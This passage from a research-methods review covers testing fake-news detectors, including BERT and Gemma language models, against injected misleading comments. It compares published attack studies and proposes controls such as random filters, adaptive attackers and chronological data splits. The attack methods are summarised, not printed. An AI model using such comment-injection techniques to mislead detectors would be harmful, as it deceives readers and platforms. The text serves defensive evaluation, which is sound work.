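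A tester should also try hard to strengthen the attack. Le and colleagues report that the older attacks succeeded 89% of the time on average when they started from comments retrieved from related articles, but only 75% when they started from the article's title. A weak starting point could therefore make a filter look better than it is. Testing by people other than the filter's developers also helps, and it is easier when the code is public. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the developers had not released the code.

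A control detector trained on articles alone would make the results much easier to interpret, because it would show whether filtering comments works any better than ignoring them.

A comment filter should also be compared with one that deletes the same share of comments at random. Random deletion can look like a strong defence when an attack depends on a single comment. If it removes 95% of all comments, it removes the injected one 95% of the time, whatever that comment says. This control would be especially useful for the filter by Chang and colleagues, which kept only 5% of replies in its strictest setting.

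Finally, the results apply only to the detector used in the test. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* reports that attacks on Gemma, a modern language model, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on the older BERT. Those attacks modified the text being assessed and added no comments, but a platform that replaces its detector should still repeat the test.

### How the published studies compare

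The table shows how three studies of injected comments compare with this list. The column for Koren and colleagues covers their two-page 2024 abstract, not their longer 2025 journal article.

| What a test should report | Le and colleagues | Koren and colleagues, 2024 abstract | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and false removal rates at several thresholds | One threshold; no false removal rate for an article's own comments | Not in the abstract | No filter tested |
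| Accuracy with no attack | Only without the filter | Approximate, without a filter | Only before robust training |
| Attack success in both directions | Yes, but demotion only white-box and without the filter | Both tested, no rates given | Yes, for one detector |
| Attack ratio and number of genuine comments | Yes, but without the filter | With and without existing comments | Number of injected comments only |
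| Adaptive attacker with a stated budget | Partly adaptive, no overall budget | One comment; no defence to adapt to | No |
| Detector trained without comments | No | Not in the abstract | No |
| Random filter | No | Not in the abstract | No |

Only Le and colleagues tested a filter. Koren and colleagues studied an attack and Tong and colleagues studied adversarial training, so some of their gaps reflect a different purpose. Le and colleagues could have filled several of their own gaps with the data they had. Running the filter on test articles with no injected comments would have given the false removal rate and the accuracy with no attack.

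Their attack was partly adaptive because it used the filter's relevance measure to choose among candidate comments. The program was trained without the filter, so a fully adaptive attack might have done better.

### When attacker and defender share their data

In the MALCOM study, the surrogate and target detectors were trained on the same articles, comments and labels. If an actress happened to appear mostly in fake articles, every detector could learn to associate her name with fake news, and a comment that exploited this would work on all of them. Le and colleagues recommend that platforms build private datasets and rely less on public fact-checks, although this could leave them with fewer training examples.

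A fairer test would divide the training articles between attacker and defender. Carlini and Wagner did something similar with images. They took the detector with randomly disabled parts and trained two copies on different data. On handwritten digits, 90% of the attacks on one copy also fooled the other. Against another detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training data had to alter images no more than one who knew everything about the detector. Keeping data private may therefore protect a platform less than expected, but this would have to be tested with comments. Le and colleagues left that to future work, along with whether comments learned from political news would work on health news.

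### Old stories in the test set

Researchers usually split a dataset into training and test articles at random. This can put reports of the same event in both sets, so much of the test content also appears in the training data.

In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) measured how the choice of training and test data affects scores on PHEME, one of the two datasets in the MALCOM study. They trained BERT on the posts without comments. Its F1 score was 84.8 with a random split, but 73.7 when they trained it on older posts and tested it on newer ones. When they tested it on events missing from its training data, its average F1 score was 70.7.

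Near-copies of training posts made up 16% of the random test set and 3% of the chronological one. Removing them would not fix the problem, because by the paper's counts, BERT classified 87% of the random test posts correctly and 86% of those that were not near-copies. Its accuracy was 74% with the chronological split, so most of the gap probably comes from events and topics shared by the training and test posts.

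*Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to models that use comments. The table shows macro-F1 for BERT, which used only the post, and for a transformer that used the post and its comments.

| Split | Weibo16, post only | Weibo16, with comments | Weibo20, post only | Weibo20, with comments |
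|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.918 | 0.955 | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Train on older, test on newer | 0.888 | 0.946 | 0.732 | 0.850 |
| Train on newer, test on older | 0.808 | 0.793 | 0.898 | 0.938 |

On Weibo20, the comment-reading model's lead grew from 4 points to 12 when the test posts were newer than the training posts. The two models differ in design, so comments may not explain the whole lead. On Weibo16, the lead disappeared when the test posts were older than the training posts. Still, the Weibo20 result suggests that comments can matter more when a story is unfamiliar, so wrongly removing one would do more harm then.

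The same study found that the models relied too heavily on the original post and too little on the rest of the discussion. In one example, two Weibo users posted the same rumour about an actor's death, and commenters denied it under one post but supported it under the other. If one copy is in the training set, a detector can recognise the other from its text and make little use of the comments. An attack through the comments would then look weaker than it would against a new rumour.

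Random splits can also help the attacker. Le and colleagues took their human comments from related training articles, but a new event may not have any related articles yet. Random splits can help the filter too. Le and colleagues trained their filter's topic model on the text of all the articles, apparently including the test set, so its training data already contained the words it needed to judge relevance. It's therefore unclear whether a chronological split would raise or lower the published attack success rates. Neither Le and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues describe their splits as chronological.

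The labels cause further problems because they come from a small number of public datasets. In Weibo16, the false posts come from the platform's fact-checking service and the true ones from mainstream news sources, so a detector can score well by recognising professional reporting. The false and true posts also come from different periods, according to Mu and colleagues, so any topic or expression that dates a post could reveal its label. Comments contain such clues too. Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of Weibo16, and their paper doesn't show whether that version has the same problem.

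Archived discussions may include comments written after a fact-check that repeat its verdict. A filter that deleted these comments would seem to discard valuable evidence, even though a detector would not have had them in time. A test should therefore use only the comments available when the detector has to decide. It should also keep all data from some events out of training.

### Comments added to a finished discussion

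In all three studies, the researchers injected comments into stored data, so moderators could not delete them, ranking systems could not push them down and readers could not reply. On a live platform, an obvious falsehood might attract corrections, which could help the detector more than the original comment hurt it. It might also provoke an argument that the detector misreads.

Offline tests could also underestimate attackers. A real attacker can watch the discussion, answer critics, delete a comment that isn't working and post another. If the platform labels the article fake, later commenters may react to the label, which changes the evidence for the detector's next verdict.

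Researchers can make offline tests more realistic by replaying each discussion in its original order, injecting comments at chosen times and recording the detector's verdict after ten minutes, an hour and a day. This would show whether a filter protects an article early enough to matter, though the original commenters couldn't respond to the attack. A platform could also measure false removals under real conditions by running a filter on live comments without deleting any, then having people review a sample of those it would have removed. Measuring attack success on live comments is harder, because planting misleading comments under real news would deceive readers. Using a closed forum with volunteers would avoid this, but the volunteers might behave differently if they knew some comments were fake.
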